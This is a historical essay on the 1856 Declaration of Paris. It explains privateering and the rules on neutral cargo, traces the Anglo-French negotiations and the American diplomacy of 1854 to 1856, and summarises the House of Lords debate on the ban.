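# Why the 1856 Declaration of Paris Abolished Privateering

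## Privateering, neutral rights and the four rules of 1856

The Declaration of Paris is a short treaty about war at sea. Seven powers signed it on 16 April 1856, seventeen days after the treaty that ended the Crimean War, in which Britain, France, Sardinia and Turkey had fought Russia. It abolished privateering, the practice by which a state at war licensed privately owned ships to capture enemy merchant ships for profit. Its other three rules limited how far a state at war (a belligerent) may interfere with the trade of states outside the war (neutrals). Almost every state eventually joined, with the major exception of the United States.

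Privateering dated from the late Middle Ages. It let a government short of warships send out raiders at investors' expense, and it forced the enemy to use its own warships to guard merchant ships. The signatories abolished it in a five-word sentence, for reasons that are less straightforward than they seem.

### From commission to auction

Before a voyage, a ship's owners applied to their government, or to a colonial governor acting for it, for a letter of marque, the public commission that made a privateer lawful. In 1741 the governor of Rhode Island, Richard Ward, issued one to Benjamin Norton, captain of the sloop *Revenge*, to use against Spanish ships. Private money paid for the ship, the guns and the stores. Finding a crew could take longer than finding the money. Norton started with 41 hands and three slaves, sent away six men as mutinous, and stayed in Huntington Bay until mid-July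 looking for more sailors and a doctor.

At sea the captain stopped merchant ships and read their papers. If the ship or the cargo seemed to belong to the enemy, he put some of his own men aboard and sent her to a friendly port. A prize court, which judged captures at sea, then decided whether the capture was lawful. If the judge condemned the ship or cargo, it became a prize, the captor's property, and went to auction. The investors, the captain and the crew each received a percentage of the proceeds, and the state usually took a cut. If the judge found the capture unlawful, the owners got their property back.

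Privateers could themselves be captured and licensed to sail for the enemy. In 1814 the New York privateer *Henry Guilder* took a merchantman carrying indigo worth $40,000. A British frigate captured the privateer in July, and by the end of August she had a new name, a Barbados owner and a British letter of marque.

A prize was worth little until it reached a port with buyers, so a neutral state could seriously harm privateers just by keeping them and their prizes out. Sweden and Denmark announced such a policy in January 1854, allowing prizes in only when they were in distress, as Piggott (1919) records in *The Declaration of Paris 1856*. Sir Francis Piggott, a British lawyer, thought the Declaration a disaster and printed the diplomatic papers at length to show it.

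A privateer differed from a pirate in holding a commission and being bound by its limits. Pirates robbed anyone at any time, while a privateer could attack only enemy trade, and neutral trade that broke the rules of war, only during the war, and had to bring his captures before a court. In practice, a captain weeks from home who took a neutral ship on a flimsy pretext differed from a pirate mainly in having to justify the capture to a court later.

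A warship differed from a privateer in that the state owned it, paid for it and commanded its officers. Profit did not clearly separate the two, because naval crews also received prize money for the merchant ships they took. In March 1854 James Buchanan, then the American minister in London and later president, told the British foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, that he saw no real moral difference between a navy cruiser robbing a merchant ship and a privateer doing the same. Buchanan had an interest in saying so, since his country had a small navy and a great many merchant ships. But the Declaration did not remove the similarity he described, and after 1856 a warship could still capture an enemy merchant ship, sell it and share out the money.

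### Russian hemp and Danish grain

The rest of the Declaration concerns neutral trade, and one example illustrates most of it. Suppose Britain and France are at war with Russia while Denmark is neutral. A Danish ship leaves Riga for Amsterdam with Russian hemp, and a Russian ship leaves Copenhagen for Lisbon with a Danish merchant's grain. The Declaration's rules determine what a British or French captain may seize.

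Neither cargo is contraband, meaning goods useful for war that a belligerent may seize on their way to its enemy, even from neutrals. The hemp is a Russian export, though hemp being shipped to Russia might well qualify because it is used to make rigging.

Britain decided whether to seize cargo by who owned it. In a war with Russia, it would take Russian hemp off a neutral Danish ship and let the ship go, and it would seize a Russian ship but return any Danish grain on board. By the 1850s, France went by the ship's flag instead. It would let the Danish ship pass with the Russian hemp, and it would seize the Russian ship with all its cargo, including the Danish grain.

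| | Traditional British practice | Traditional French practice | Under the Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish ship, Russian hemp | Seize the hemp, release the ship | Let both pass | Both pass |
| Russian ship, Danish grain | Seize the ship, return the grain | Seize both | Seize the ship, return the grain |

The last column combines the more generous half of each country's practice. Britain gave up its claim to seize the hemp (enemy goods on neutral ships), and France gave up its claim to seize the grain (neutral goods on enemy ships). Popular accounts often reverse these concessions and say Britain surrendered a right to seize neutral goods on enemy ships, which it had not claimed. The Spectator (1919), reviewing Piggott's book, correctly said that the rule protecting enemy goods under a neutral flag was the one that went against settled British policy, and that Britain's acceptance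 of it amazed the other powers.

"Enemy goods" could also belong to British subjects. In February 1854 British merchants in Riga asked what their status would be if war came. The reply, which followed the government's legal advice, was that anyone living and trading in an enemy country counted as an enemy, whatever his birth. The Royal Navy could therefore take the Russian hemp on the Danish ship even if it belonged to an Englishman living and trading in Russia.

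The French maxim "free ships, free goods" protected enemy cargo on neutral ships, except contraband. Buchanan explained to Clarendon why this mattered to neutrals in practice. If ownership decides whether cargo can be seized, a boarding officer has to investigate who owns every bale in the hold, and he stands to profit from the answer. The neutral captain resents this, tempers rise, and two governments end up exchanging angry notes. If the flag decides, the officer need only check that the flag is genuine and that there is no contraband aboard. Buchanan suggested pairing this rule with the harsher French maxim "enemy ships, enemy goods", which let belligerents seize neutral cargo on enemy ships. They would then gain nearly as much from that cargo as they lost by sparing enemy cargo on neutral ships, and a neutral merchant who used an enemy ship would at least know the risk.

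Governments disagreed about whether any of this was already law. Russia, Sweden and Denmark formed a league in 1780, the Armed Neutrality, to assert the neutral flag as a right. But Thomas Jefferson, as American secretary of state, told the French envoy in 1793 that the British practice was the long-established general rule, and that free ships made free goods only where a treaty said so. The documents Piggott prints suggest that Jefferson was right, and that the neutrals were presenting a change they wanted as existing law.

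Britain also claimed, under its Rule of 1756, that neutrals may not take up in war a trade the enemy closed to them in peace. Empires commonly kept their colonial and coastal trade for their own ships. When the Royal Navy drove those ships off the sea, the empire would invite neutrals in so that goods such as sugar kept arriving. Britain argued that such a neutral was rescuing the enemy from the effects of the war. In the Danish example, the Rule would apply if the ship carried her hemp from one Russian port to another and Russia had reserved that trade for Russians in peacetime. The United States had always denied that the Rule was lawful. Britain suspended it for the Crimean War, and the Declaration does not mention it.

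### What the Declaration says and whom it binds

The wording given by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* comes to four rules:

1. "Privateering is, and remains, abolished."
2. A neutral flag protects enemy goods, except contraband.
3. Neutral goods, except contraband, are safe from capture under an enemy flag.
4. A blockade binds neutrals only if it is effective, meaning that the blockading force is really sufficient to prevent access to the enemy's coast.

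The blockade rule was meant to stop governments from closing a whole coastline by proclamation, without sending a ship. Neutral ships that tried to enter a blockaded port could be captured, so even a blockade that existed only on paper threatened their trade. The rule required "sufficient" force, but how much that meant remained open to argument. During the Crimean War, the allied admirals proposed to blockade Russia's Black Sea ports by waiting at the entrance of the Bosphorus, hundreds of miles away. According to Piggott, the proposal dismayed the statesmen and lawyers at home.

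The word "remains" in the first rule refers to 1854, when Britain and France promised to issue no letters of marque and to spare most neutral trade, but only for the Crimean War. The Declaration made those promises permanent and added the rule on blockade.

The signatories were Britain, France, Russia, Austria, Prussia, Sardinia and Turkey, all of which except Austria and Prussia had fought in the Crimean War. Clarendon laid the declaration before the House of Lords twelve days after the signing. When Lord Brougham asked whether it would do away with privateering, Clarendon said yes (Hansard, the official record of debates, 28 April 1856). Parliament had not voted on it beforehand, and no one ratified it. The Attorney General, Sir Richard Webster, told the Commons in 1898 that the government had received the draft on 7 April 1856, that the Queen had approved it the next day, and that it needed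 no ratification because it had no ratification clause (Hansard, 3 May 1898).

The Declaration "shall not be binding, except between those Powers who have acceded". Britain therefore could not license privateers in a war with France, but Britain and the United States, which never joined, had made no such promise to each other. Piggott applied the same clause to cargoes on neutral ships. If Britain fought Russia, Russian hemp on a Danish ship was safe because all three states were parties, but he argued that the same hemp lost its protection on an American ship. Piggott was looking for faults, but the text gives his argument reasonable support. Webster was more cautious. He said, in Hansard for 21 April 1898, that the Declaration bound Britain, and that nobody could determine beforehand what Britain's rights would be against an enemy who refused to follow its principles.

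The first rule is also narrower than the word "abolished" suggests. States promised not to license privateers, but the rule sets no penalty and does not mention the privateers themselves, so a captain with a valid commission from a state outside the treaty did not become a criminal in 1856. Several American treaties already went further. If one country was at war and the other neutral, citizens of the neutral country who took a privateering commission against the belligerent from its enemy would count as pirates. Clarendon had praised those treaties to Buchanan in 1854, but he and his colleagues did not include a similar provision in the Declaration.

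At their last meeting the delegates added a condition, called indivisibility, that does not appear in the Declaration. A state had to accept all four rules or none, and any future agreement the parties made on neutral rights had to rest on all four. Piggott found this baffling, since privateering and blockades have no logical connection.

Sources differ on the number of parties. *Paris Declaration, 1856*, a copy of the Red Cross entry on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, lists 65, while *Humanitarian Law*, an undated list of treaties, lists 55. Neither source explains how the parties were counted. Both figures seem to be totals of governments that joined at some point, many of which no longer exist. UK Parliament's treaty records show that the German state of Hesse-Cassel acceded in June 1856 and the duchy of Parma in August. Within about ten years, Prussia had absorbed Hesse-Cassel and Italy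 had absorbed Parma. Spain joined only in 1908, according to the FCDO's *Accession of Spain to the Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* (1908), the Foreign Office's copy of the papers. Piggott lists seven "indirect" adherents, including Siam and Honduras, which accepted the principles through separate treaties. Different treatment of such cases could explain part of the difference of ten, though that is a guess.

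### Four explanations

Four explanations for the ban are in circulation, and more than one of them could be true.

One explanation is that the Declaration was a bargain. Britain stopped taking enemy goods from neutral ships, and in return it got rid of privateers, which threatened its merchant fleet, the largest in the world. *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013), an article in the *International History Review*, describes the Declaration as a package deal aimed at the United States, whose plans for a war with Britain rested on privateers. British papers from before the signing that link the two concessions would strongly support this explanation. The requirement that states accept all four rules or none already points that way, since it stopped them from taking only the rules they liked. The explanation would be weaker if Britain had already decided to give up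 seizing enemy goods from neutral ships and only afterwards described the end of privateering as what it got in return. Piggott rejected the idea of a bargain and held that Britain gave up both privateering and its old right of seizure "in return for nothing at all".

Another explanation is that professional steam navies had made privateers obsolete, so the powers renounced something they no longer needed. Figures on the speed and cost of warships would support this, as would a fall in the number of privateers before 1856 that peace alone cannot explain. However, some evidence that governments still feared or valued privateers weakens the explanation. In April 1854 the American secretary of state, William Marcy, refused to consider total suppression of privateering because the United States might need its merchant ships in a war. States do not usually insist on keeping a useless weapon, although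 they may keep a weak one as a bargaining chip.

Governments may instead have abolished privateering because they could not control the men they licensed. Court records would support this if they showed that privateers made unlawful captures or mistreated crews more often than warships did, as would private letters in which ministers gave this reason. Clarendon wrote to a friend in March 1854 that he saw no reason to license "robbery by sea", but that objection applies even to privateers who behaved well. And if privateers had been unruly for centuries, something else must have changed by 1856 to prompt abolition.

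The last possible explanation is that privateers caused quarrels with neutral states. In the Declaration's preamble, the signatories complain of "deplorable disputes" over maritime law, which could lead to "serious difficulties, and even conflicts". *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*, a chapter from a history of Britain and the American Civil War, mentions a danger in 1854 of driving a neutral country into alliance with Russia. The powers did worry about neutrals, but this explains the ban on privateers only if privateers caused a good share of the trouble. If warships caused most of it, the rules on cargoes and blockades would have dealt with the problem, and the powers could have left privateering alone. Testing this explanation would require sorting neutral governments' complaints by whether a privateer or a warship had made the capture.

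## The diplomatic papers: how the 1856 terms were reached

Ministers worked out most of what became the Declaration in the first three months of 1854, before Britain and France went to war with Russia. They were in a hurry and wanted rules only for that war. Turning those rules into a permanent treaty took two more years and a quarrel with the United States. During that quarrel, the British government became willing to make a lasting concession to end privateering.

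### Swedish ports and American sailors

Turkey and Russia had been fighting since October 1853, and by early January the British and French fleets were in the Black Sea. On 2 January 1854 Sweden and Denmark sent identical notes to London, Paris and St Petersburg. In a wider war, they would admit warships to most of their ports and turn away privateers. In return they claimed "all security and all facilities" for their ships and cargoes. The claim for cargoes mattered most, because a Swedish ship carrying Russian goods would be secure only if its flag protected the goods.

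In the autumn, the king of Sweden told the French minister in Stockholm that his declaration would include the principle of "free ships, free goods." In December his foreign minister, Baron Stjerneld, warned the British minister that if Britain refused the principle, it would be at war with the United States within six months. Piggott, who worked through the Foreign Office's files, could not tell whether Stjerneld knew of talks with Washington or was only remembering the early years of the century. By February the Swedes had heard that they could not count on American support.

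Clarendon answered on 20 January that the British government had learned of their policy with satisfaction and would support their neutral position. Piggott concluded that Clarendon had accepted the principle of "free ships, free goods" by the middle of January, but this infers a good deal from a polite letter. Four weeks later Clarendon sent the warning that the navy could take the Riga merchants' goods out of neutral ships, and in late February he told Buchanan that the Cabinet had not decided. The Swedes themselves said they would not press him for an explicit answer.

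He also had a practical reason to be agreeable. The allied fleets would have to operate in the Baltic, where Russia had ports and they had none. Russia asked Sweden to close its harbours to every belligerent, arguing that a neutral must treat both sides alike. Closing them would have hurt only the allies, and the Swedish king refused. That made it a bad time to start a dispute with the king over hemp.

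The allies also worried that American sailors would serve as Russian privateers. A government could license foreigners as privateers, so Russia, whose navy was no match for the two allied fleets, might acquire a force of commerce raiders by issuing commissions abroad. In February 1854 the French government learned that the Tsar was seeking American consent to do this. John Mason, the American minister in Paris, reported on 22 March that nothing in the American position caused more apprehension. Piggott later found no record of any American who took up a Russian letter of marque.

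Mason replied that the United States had a very long coast, and that the government in Washington would often hear of a privateer fitting out too late to stop her. The law against such ventures would therefore work only if the public supported it, he argued. American merchants would support it if the war left them a safe and profitable trade, which depended on how the allies treated neutral cargo. If the allies spared that cargo, the shipowners would help to catch the privateers. The argument was self-serving, since Mason's countrymen would earn the profits, but it was also quite plausible, and it linked neutral rights to privateering without appealing to humanity.

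Britain had already tried a more direct approach. *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering* (Hattendorf, 2015), a review of the historian Jan Martin Lemnitzer's book of the same name, dates the first suggestion of a ban to 1853. By early 1854 Clarendon had privately proposed to France and the United States that they agree to suppress privateering. Under the plan, anyone who carried a letter of marque in a future war would be treated as a pirate. The French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, recalled that France thought privateering should end but wanted progress on the rest of maritime law at the same time. He published this recollection in 1868, when it made him look far-sighted, and Piggott notes that he never insisted on the point during the 1854 negotiations.

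The Americans were unreceptive. When Clarendon praised their older treaties that punished some privateers as pirates, Buchanan told Washington that fear for British commerce had "doubtless" given Clarendon the idea. Marcy did not think the president would allow such a clause in any new treaty.

### What Britain and France gave each other

The allies had their own problem, because the British and French fleets were about to operate in the same seas under opposite rules for seizing cargo. A British captain might seize Russian hemp from a Danish ship that a French captain had just let go.

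Drouyn saw in January that debating which country was right would get nowhere. He proposed that for this war each side should refrain from any capture that the other considered illegal. A compromise could only work through restraint, because a government can decline to use a right without admitting that it never had it, but it can hardly carry out seizures that it has always denounced. The two countries would therefore make only the captures that both already allowed, which gave neutrals the milder half of each system.

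He also argued on political grounds that Sweden and Denmark remembered the Armed Neutrality, and that if Britain revived its old claims, the league might re-form and its members might move closer to Russia, as might the United States. By his account, the British ministers recognised the strength of these arguments but replied that they could not be seen to abandon the country's ancient maritime law.

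Clarendon was willing to go further in private. His letter of 2 March condemning "robbery by sea" was to Lord Shaftesbury, the social reformer. In it he added that he wanted to bring British practice on neutral flags closer to other countries' wishes at the same time as he dealt with privateering, but that he was not yet prepared to say so in public. So he was already thinking of changing both together two years before the Congress of Paris.

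On 14 March Lord Cowley, the British ambassador in Paris, handed over a draft. Britain would let enemy goods pass on neutral ships and would not seize neutral goods on enemy ships. Boarding officers would check a ship's nationality and look only for contraband and enemy despatches. Britain would issue no letters of marque, and would treat any British subject who accepted one as a pirate. Two days later Clarendon read the text to Buchanan, who said its terms for neutral goods on enemy ships were more generous than he had dared to hope. Clarendon told him that their earlier conversation had done much to persuade the Cabinet.

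For its part, France would stop seizing neutral cargoes such as the Danish grain. Drouyn explained on 24 March that this was a real sacrifice, because French sailors would lose prize money, which might require a new law, and Russian owners might get their cargoes through on Russian ships by disguising them as neutral property. In Piggott's reading, Drouyn considered this a fair return for the British concession.

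The British draft also contained a clause that almost prevented the agreement, because it applied the Rule of 1756 to Russia's coastal and colonial trade. Piggott attributes the clause to the government's law officers. Drouyn objected that France had always opposed the Rule and had signed treaters against it. In later wars, the Rule could also be used against France but not Britain, because Britain had opened its coastal and colonial trade to foreigners and France had not. He also doubted that the clause was worth the trouble. Few Baltic ports had any coastal trade, and the fleets could blockade them. That left Russia's trade with its American territory, where enforcing the Rule might mean seizing ships from the United States.

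Above all, he said, the concession could not come from France. Britain believed that the law of nations supported the Rule, so it could waive the Rule for one war without giving up its claim to it. France could not announce a prohibition it considered unlawful.

War was days away, and drafts between London and Paris were crossing in transit. On Saturday 25 March Cowley telegraphed that Drouyn would accept the first British draft if the coasting-trade clause were removed. At eleven on Sunday morning the Foreign Office replied that it did not think it could make any more changes. At half past nine that night it reported further changes, "though we cannot abandon our principle". On Tuesday Drouyn still believed that the clause remained and that France would have to publish a separate declaration. According to his memoir, the Cabinet met again at the last moment and, after a long argument, struck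 the clause out.

The Queen's declaration appeared on 28 March, immediately before the declaration of war, and the French emperor approved an identical text the next day. Britain waived "for the present" its right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships, but kept its rights to seize contraband and to enforce blockades maintained with adequate force. The Queen wished to confine the war "to the regularly organised forces of the country" and had no "present intention" of issuing letters of marque to privateers. An Order in Council of 15 April then allowed neutrals to carry on all trade with ports that the allies had not blockaded, which suspended the Rule of 1756. Marcy had written a strong protest against the Rule two days earlier, but it was still in Washington when the order came out and cannot have influenced it.

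The March correspondence that Piggott prints barely mentions letters of marque. The allies haggled over hemp, grain and coastal trade, but they agreed without dispute to issue no commissions to privateers. Neither government had planned to use privateers against Russia. On 30 March, however, the French foreign ministry told its diplomats that the new advantages for neutrals depended on neutral governments keeping their subjects out of the war. On 21 April the British minister in Washington made a more specific request. He hoped that, in "the spirit of just reciprocity", the United States would refuse to equip or supply Russian privateers, shut its ports to them and their prizes, and stop its citizens from joining them. This was very nearly the exchange that Mason had described a month before.

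### Marcy's half of the bargain

Marcy replied on 28 April 1854 with what historians call the First Marcy Note. He welcomed the protection of enemy goods under neutral flags and promised that the United States would observe strict neutrality. He argued that if Britain wanted to spare neutral trade in this war, it would presumably want to do so in the next, and that the powers should jointly declare the rule a permanent part of international law. He did not offer to give up privateering, which he had already refused to discuss.

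Marcy followed the note with a draft treaty containing two rules, that a neutral flag protects enemy goods and that neutral goods are safe on enemy ships, with the usual exception for contraband. Russia signed in 1854, the Two Sicilies in 1855 and Peru in 1856. According to Piggott, France was about to sign too. The Russian treaty allowed any other country to join by a formal declaration and to enjoy the same rights as the two original parties. Marcy's plan was therefore close to what the Congress of Paris later produced, a general code that any country could join, except that his version left every government free to license privateers.

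The danger to Britain was clearest in the case of a future war with the United States. Britain's promises of 1854 would lapse when peace came. If ministers then returned to the old practice, they would be seizing American goods from the ships of neutral countries that had all agreed by treaty that such goods were safe. The neutrals would blame Britain, and France, its ally, would side with them. If ministers signed Marcy's treaty instead, they would lose the power to stop American trade carried in neutral ships, while American privateers could still attack British merchant ships.

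Drouyn had shown how this pressure might work even before Marcy sent his note. On 27 March, while trying to get the Rule of 1756 removed, he warned London that the United States had proposed a treaty to France on neutral rights. If Britain and France published opposite doctrines, he wrote, he would have no way of refusing it. He was using the American offer to hurry Britain along, but he could make the same threat again at any time after the war.

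### Clarendon's advice to Portugal

Marcy invited Portugal, among other countries, to join. Its government asked Clarendon for advice through Sir Richard Pakenham, the British minister in Lisbon. Clarendon replied that Portugal must decide for itself whether to accept the rule of "free ships, free goods", but he strongly advised it to do so only if the United States gave up letters of marque. He wrote that any maritime power at war with the Americans would gain enormously from a ban, because privateering was "so attractive to the adventurous spirit and buccaneering habits of American citizens" that they would take to it in formidable numbers and with great success.

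The most useful document in Piggott's book is this memorandum, which he printed in a footnote because he found it among miscellaneous papers after his main text was in type. In the main text he denies that there was any bargain, and complains that a straightforward exchange of free ships for the end of American privateering would at least have been intelligible. The memorandum shows Clarendon recommending that exchange. Piggott conceded that Clarendon seemed to have had the idea in mind for some time, but did not withdraw the complaint.

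He gives no date for the memorandum. It must have been written after the American invitation of 1854, and almost certainly before April 1856, since after that Clarendon could have pointed Portugal to the Declaration itself.

The advice to Portugal is hard to reconcile with two of the other explanations for the ban, that privateers were obsolete and that Britain could not control the captains it licensed. Clarendon expected American privateers to do great damage, so he did not think they, at least, were obsolete. He was worried about how effective another country's privateers would be, not about indiscipline among Britain's own.

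His letters do not all give the same reason. He wrote about barbarity and the civilisation of the age to Shaftesbury, an evangelical reformer, and about advantage in war to Portugal, a small maritime state weighing an American offer. Each reason suited its reader, and he may have believed both. The Spectator attributed the Declaration to the character of the "able, secretive, and philanthropic Lord Clarendon", but philanthropy does not explain why he wanted Portugal to accept the rule of "free ships, free goods" only if the United States gave up privateering. Purely humanitarian advice would have been to protect neutral cargo at once and work separately to end privateering.

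Private papers are better evidence of what a minister wanted others to do than of why he wanted it. Clarendon's advice shows that he linked the two concessions and had the Americans in mind. It doesn't show whether the Cabinet shared his reasoning, or whether he would have given up British seizures if no one had feared American privateers. His letter to Shaftesbury suggests that he might have. The record also has large gaps. Piggott searched for British reports of the January 1854 talks in Paris and found only Cowley's despatch of 9 February. It differs so much from Drouyn's memoir that Piggott found it hard to believe the two men were describing the same conversation.

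### The war scare of 1856

By early 1856, war between Britain and the United States was a real possibility. The two countries had fallen out over British attempts to recruit soldiers in America for the Crimean War and over rival claims in Central America. A war would have been fought largely at sea, where the Americans had a small navy but a merchant fleet that rivalled Britain's. Hattendorf describes those merchant ships, which their owners could easily convert into privateers, as the country's main strategic weapon.

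Lemnitzer (2014), in *Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us*, treats this crisis as the turning point. "Brother Jonathan" was a nickname for the United States, and the trap was Marcy's plan to use maritime law to split Britain from France. In Lemnitzer's account, the plan and the prospect of war persuaded the British government to consider granting neutral rights permanently, if the treaty also committed the Americans to a ban on privateering. Britain told the French government, which then proposed a treaty among all the powers at the upcoming congress to end the Crimean War, and wrote the first draft.

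This reverses Piggott's account, in which a minister who feels guilty about British sea power drifts into accepting what the French and the neutrals had always wanted. In Lemnitzer's version, the French drafted the text, but the British devised the package to serve their own purpose. In a later chapter with the same title as his article *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, he also argues that the new universal rules were meant first to isolate the Americans and then to force them to accept abolition.

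Lemnitzer's evidence is broader than Piggott's. Hattendorf credits Lemnitzer with using primary sources from Austria, Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Piggott relied mainly on British files and Drouyn's memoir. The broader range helps in establishing who suggested what to whom, because the clearest record of a British proposal passed quietly to Paris could be in French papers.

This explanation still calls for caution, because Clarendon had hoped to change British practice on neutral flags since March 1854 and was personally happy to make part of the concession. If the whole government had agreed with him, the bargain would have been little more than a pretext. But the Cabinet of 1854 had conceded the principle of free ships, free goods only "for the present", and had insisted on the Rule of 1756 until it nearly broke the agreement with France. One minister's private opinion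 doesn't account for a permanent surrender two years later. Marcy's treaties and the war scare fit the timing much better, and they also explain why the surrender came with a ban on privateering.

The bargain was still an odd one, because Britain was making a concession to neutrals in general and trying to get the United States, which was not at the negotiations, to give up privateering in return. None of the seven signatories gave up much by renouncing privateers, which Hattendorf says were by then a largely forgotten weapon for most countries. Yeneroğlu and Budak (2024), in *American Foreign Policy and the Maritime Declaration of Paris (1856)*, describe the American government as blindsided. It had been trying to make the compromise of 1854 permanent, and it found that Britain and France had done so on terms that suited themselves.

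### All four rules or none

The delegates in Paris stayed on for several more sessions after signing the peace treaty. They signed the declaration only nine days after the draft reached London, which left very little time to argue over the wording. Piggott thought, with some reason, that the wording showed this haste.

The rules on cargo made an exception for contraband without defining it. Drawing up a list would have been impossible in the last days of a long congress, but the omission greatly benefited Britain, which could still decide for itself what counted. Britain had therefore given up less than it appeared to. During the First World War, it expanded its list so far that almost every conceivable commodity "except ostrich feathers" was liable to seizure, according to a 1929 article quoted by Yeneroğlu and Budak.

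The blockade rule was similarly loose. In the earlier dispute, the Armed Neutrality held that a port was under blockade only if warships were stationed there *and* sufficiently close to make entry dangerous. In a treaty of 1801, Russia accepted the British wording, which required the ships to be stationed there *or* sufficiently close, so a squadron cruising offshore would do. The 1856 rule required only a "sufficient" force, so both sides could claim that it supported them. Piggott suspected that the rule was aimed at British cruising squadrons, though he found no record of what the delegates said about it.

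They took more care over who would benefit. In a despatch of 13 April, Lord Palmerston, now prime minister, had set out the condition that the Declaration bind only its parties. The Americans would therefore have to give up their privateers before they could claim its protection for cargo on their ships, a protection they had wanted from Britain for decades.

The United States could still have secured its neutral rights without giving up privateering, by signing Marcy's treaty separately with countries that had signed the Declaration. At the last sitting, on 16 April, Count Walewski, the French foreign minister, who had been ambassador in London during the talks of 1854, proposed a rule of indivisibility to prevent this. The delegates adopted it, and it applied to later agreements as well as to the Declaration itself.

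The official reason for the clause was the "common interest" in keeping the four principles together. Piggott pointed out that only two of the maxims, "free ships, free goods" and "enemy ships, enemy goods", were logically connected, and that the Congress had adopted one and rejected the other. He thought that a reformer who wanted to end privateering should have asked for that alone, since each extra condition gave some country another reason to refuse. This is sensible as an account of how to get the most signatures, but it leaves out the clause's effect on the American treaties. A state that had promised to negotiate on all four rules or none could no longer accept Marcy's two.

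The pledge covered only future agreements, so Russia could keep the treaty it had signed with the United States in 1854. France had not yet signed such a treaty, and the pledge prevented it from doing so from 16 April.

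## The public debate: what supporters and opponents said the ban would do

Hansard records that on 6 May 1856 one member of the Commons praised the "most satisfactory declaration" on maritime law. On 22 May, Lord Colchester, an admiral who sat with the opposition, attacked it in the House of Lords by moving what amounted to a vote of censure.

Hansard's *International Maritime Law* gives the full debate. Colchester asked the peers to affirm that the right to take enemy goods from neutral ships was essential to a naval power, and that Britain had sometimes waived it by treaty but never abandoned it. He also asked them to regret that negotiators sent to Paris to make peace had suddenly given it up without Parliament's knowledge.

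His motion did not mention privateering. In his speech he said there could be no objection to abolishing it, though he wondered whether other nations would agree. Nobody else defended privateering that night either. The peers were arguing about what Britain had given up in exchange for the ban, and whether the ban would actually end privateering.

### Savages, prisoners and cargoes

Clarendon objected to privateering on moral grounds. He said armies thought it disgraceful to seize the property of peaceful people, even enemy subjects, yet governments licensed buccaneers to do that at sea. He could see no reason for the difference, except perhaps that fewer people saw what happened at sea. He argued that naval captains were at least "men of honour" who had to answer for their actions, while privateers wanted only plunder and differed from pirates only in having a royal licence.

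Colchester had cited the great jurists in favour of the old right of seizure. Clarendon replied that jurists had also defended killing prisoners after they surrendered. Lord Albemarle argued that civilisation advanced in stages. He said savages had first tortured and eaten their captives, then learned to kill them quickly, then to enslave them, and then to sell them. Exchanging prisoners came later, he said, and the last and highest stage would be letting a neutral flag protect cargo.

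Lord Derby, the leader of the opposition and a former prime minister, said, "Let us have no more of this talk about humanity." He doubted that Catherine the Great had challenged British seizures out of love for mankind, and he argued that stopping an enemy's trade was humane if it ended the war sooner. Colchester had similarly argued that if neutrals could carry the trade of a country whose navy had been beaten, that country could keep earning money, put all its merchant sailors into warships and fight on.

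Derby nevertheless condemned privateering as immoral because it made war a business for private gain. He welcomed its abolition "as a concession to humanity" but denied that it was a favour to England. The two front benches therefore shared the moral objection to privateers but disagreed about the cargoes. The moral objection is a poor explanation for the treaty because it doesn't explain why only one side was willing to accept the terms on cargoes in exchange for the ban.

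### The merchants' interest

The Duke of Argyll, a member of the Cabinet, suggested that the opposition had brought its motion in the Lords because it had no chance in the Commons, where the commercial classes were represented. Ministers had two different things to offer those classes, and speakers in the debate often failed to distinguish them.

Supporters said the declaration would end quarrels over neutral cargoes. Clarendon reminded the peers that American shipping had grown from about 1 million tons in 1812 to 5.3 million in 1855, and asked whether its owners would submit to British searches for enemy goods. He then asked them to imagine that France was at war with the United States and a French cruiser took a Liverpool ship into Le Havre to search her cargo for American property. The whole country, he said, would be outraged. But Clarendon had admitted a few minutes earlier that Britain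 was hardly ever neutral in a maritime war, so British merchants would seldom need the protection.

Earl Grey had better evidence from Stephen Lushington, the judge of the Admiralty Court, who had a large practice in the prize courts during the wars with revolutionary France. Lushington told him that if a boarding officer found a doubtful paper on a neutral ship, he sent the ship to a British port, where it waited a long time for a decision. The court might then release the cargo, but it compensated the owner for the delay in not one case in 500, and it often made him pay costs. Lord Carnarvon, an opposition peer, claimed that Britain had often paid generously for such delays. Unlike Carnarvon, Lushington had worked in the courts, but he was recalling events from forty or fifty years earlier.

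Grey believed this treatment had helped cause the War of 1812. His account is a strong argument for protecting neutral cargo, but it has little to do with privateers, because the cruisers and courts he described belonged to the state and could have kept acting the same way after a ban on privateering.

The second benefit was safety for British merchant ships, and here Clarendon did argue specifically for the ban. When merchantmen and privateers both depended on the wind, he said, a merchantman could get away if she was faster. But most British trade still travelled under sail, so a steam privateer, "however small", would have it at her mercy. In *Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us*, Lemnitzer agrees that navies were changing quickly to steam while most merchant ships were not. Clarendon, who had signed the ban, may have exaggerated the danger to win a vote, but he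 told Parliament that steam had made privateers more dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of saying that it had made them obsolete.

Lord Harrowby, another minister, added that Britain had suffered more harm from privateering in past wars than it had inflicted. Derby thought that if every nation used privateers, none would "gain more or suffer less" than England, because England's navy could protect its trade. Neither man gave figures.

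### "Your right arm is cut off"

Derby objected mainly on military grounds, telling ministers "Your right arm is cut off" and calling the Declaration the "Clarendon Capitulation of Paris". He argued that France had a great army, while Britain could hurt a continental power only at sea. In a war with France, the navy could not blockade the entire French coast, but under the old rule it could stop French goods wherever it met them. Under the Declaration, France could lay up its merchant fleet, use the sailors to man its warships and send its trade out under the Prussian or American flag.

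Lord Hardwicke claimed that something like this had already happened. By his rough calculation, Britain had paid Russia £17 million for its produce during two years of war. He also worried about recruitment, because sailors expected prize money and would find little to capture if an enemy sent all its trade in neutral ships.

Argyll replied that the navy would rely on blockade against Russia or the Scandinavian states. Against France, it would do best to capture French merchant ships, since the French navy depended on them for its sailors. He argued that searching neutral ships for French cargo would add little, because a neutral merchant could easily pretend to own it. According to Grey, one man had protected £1.7 million of the Dutch East India Company's property in this way.

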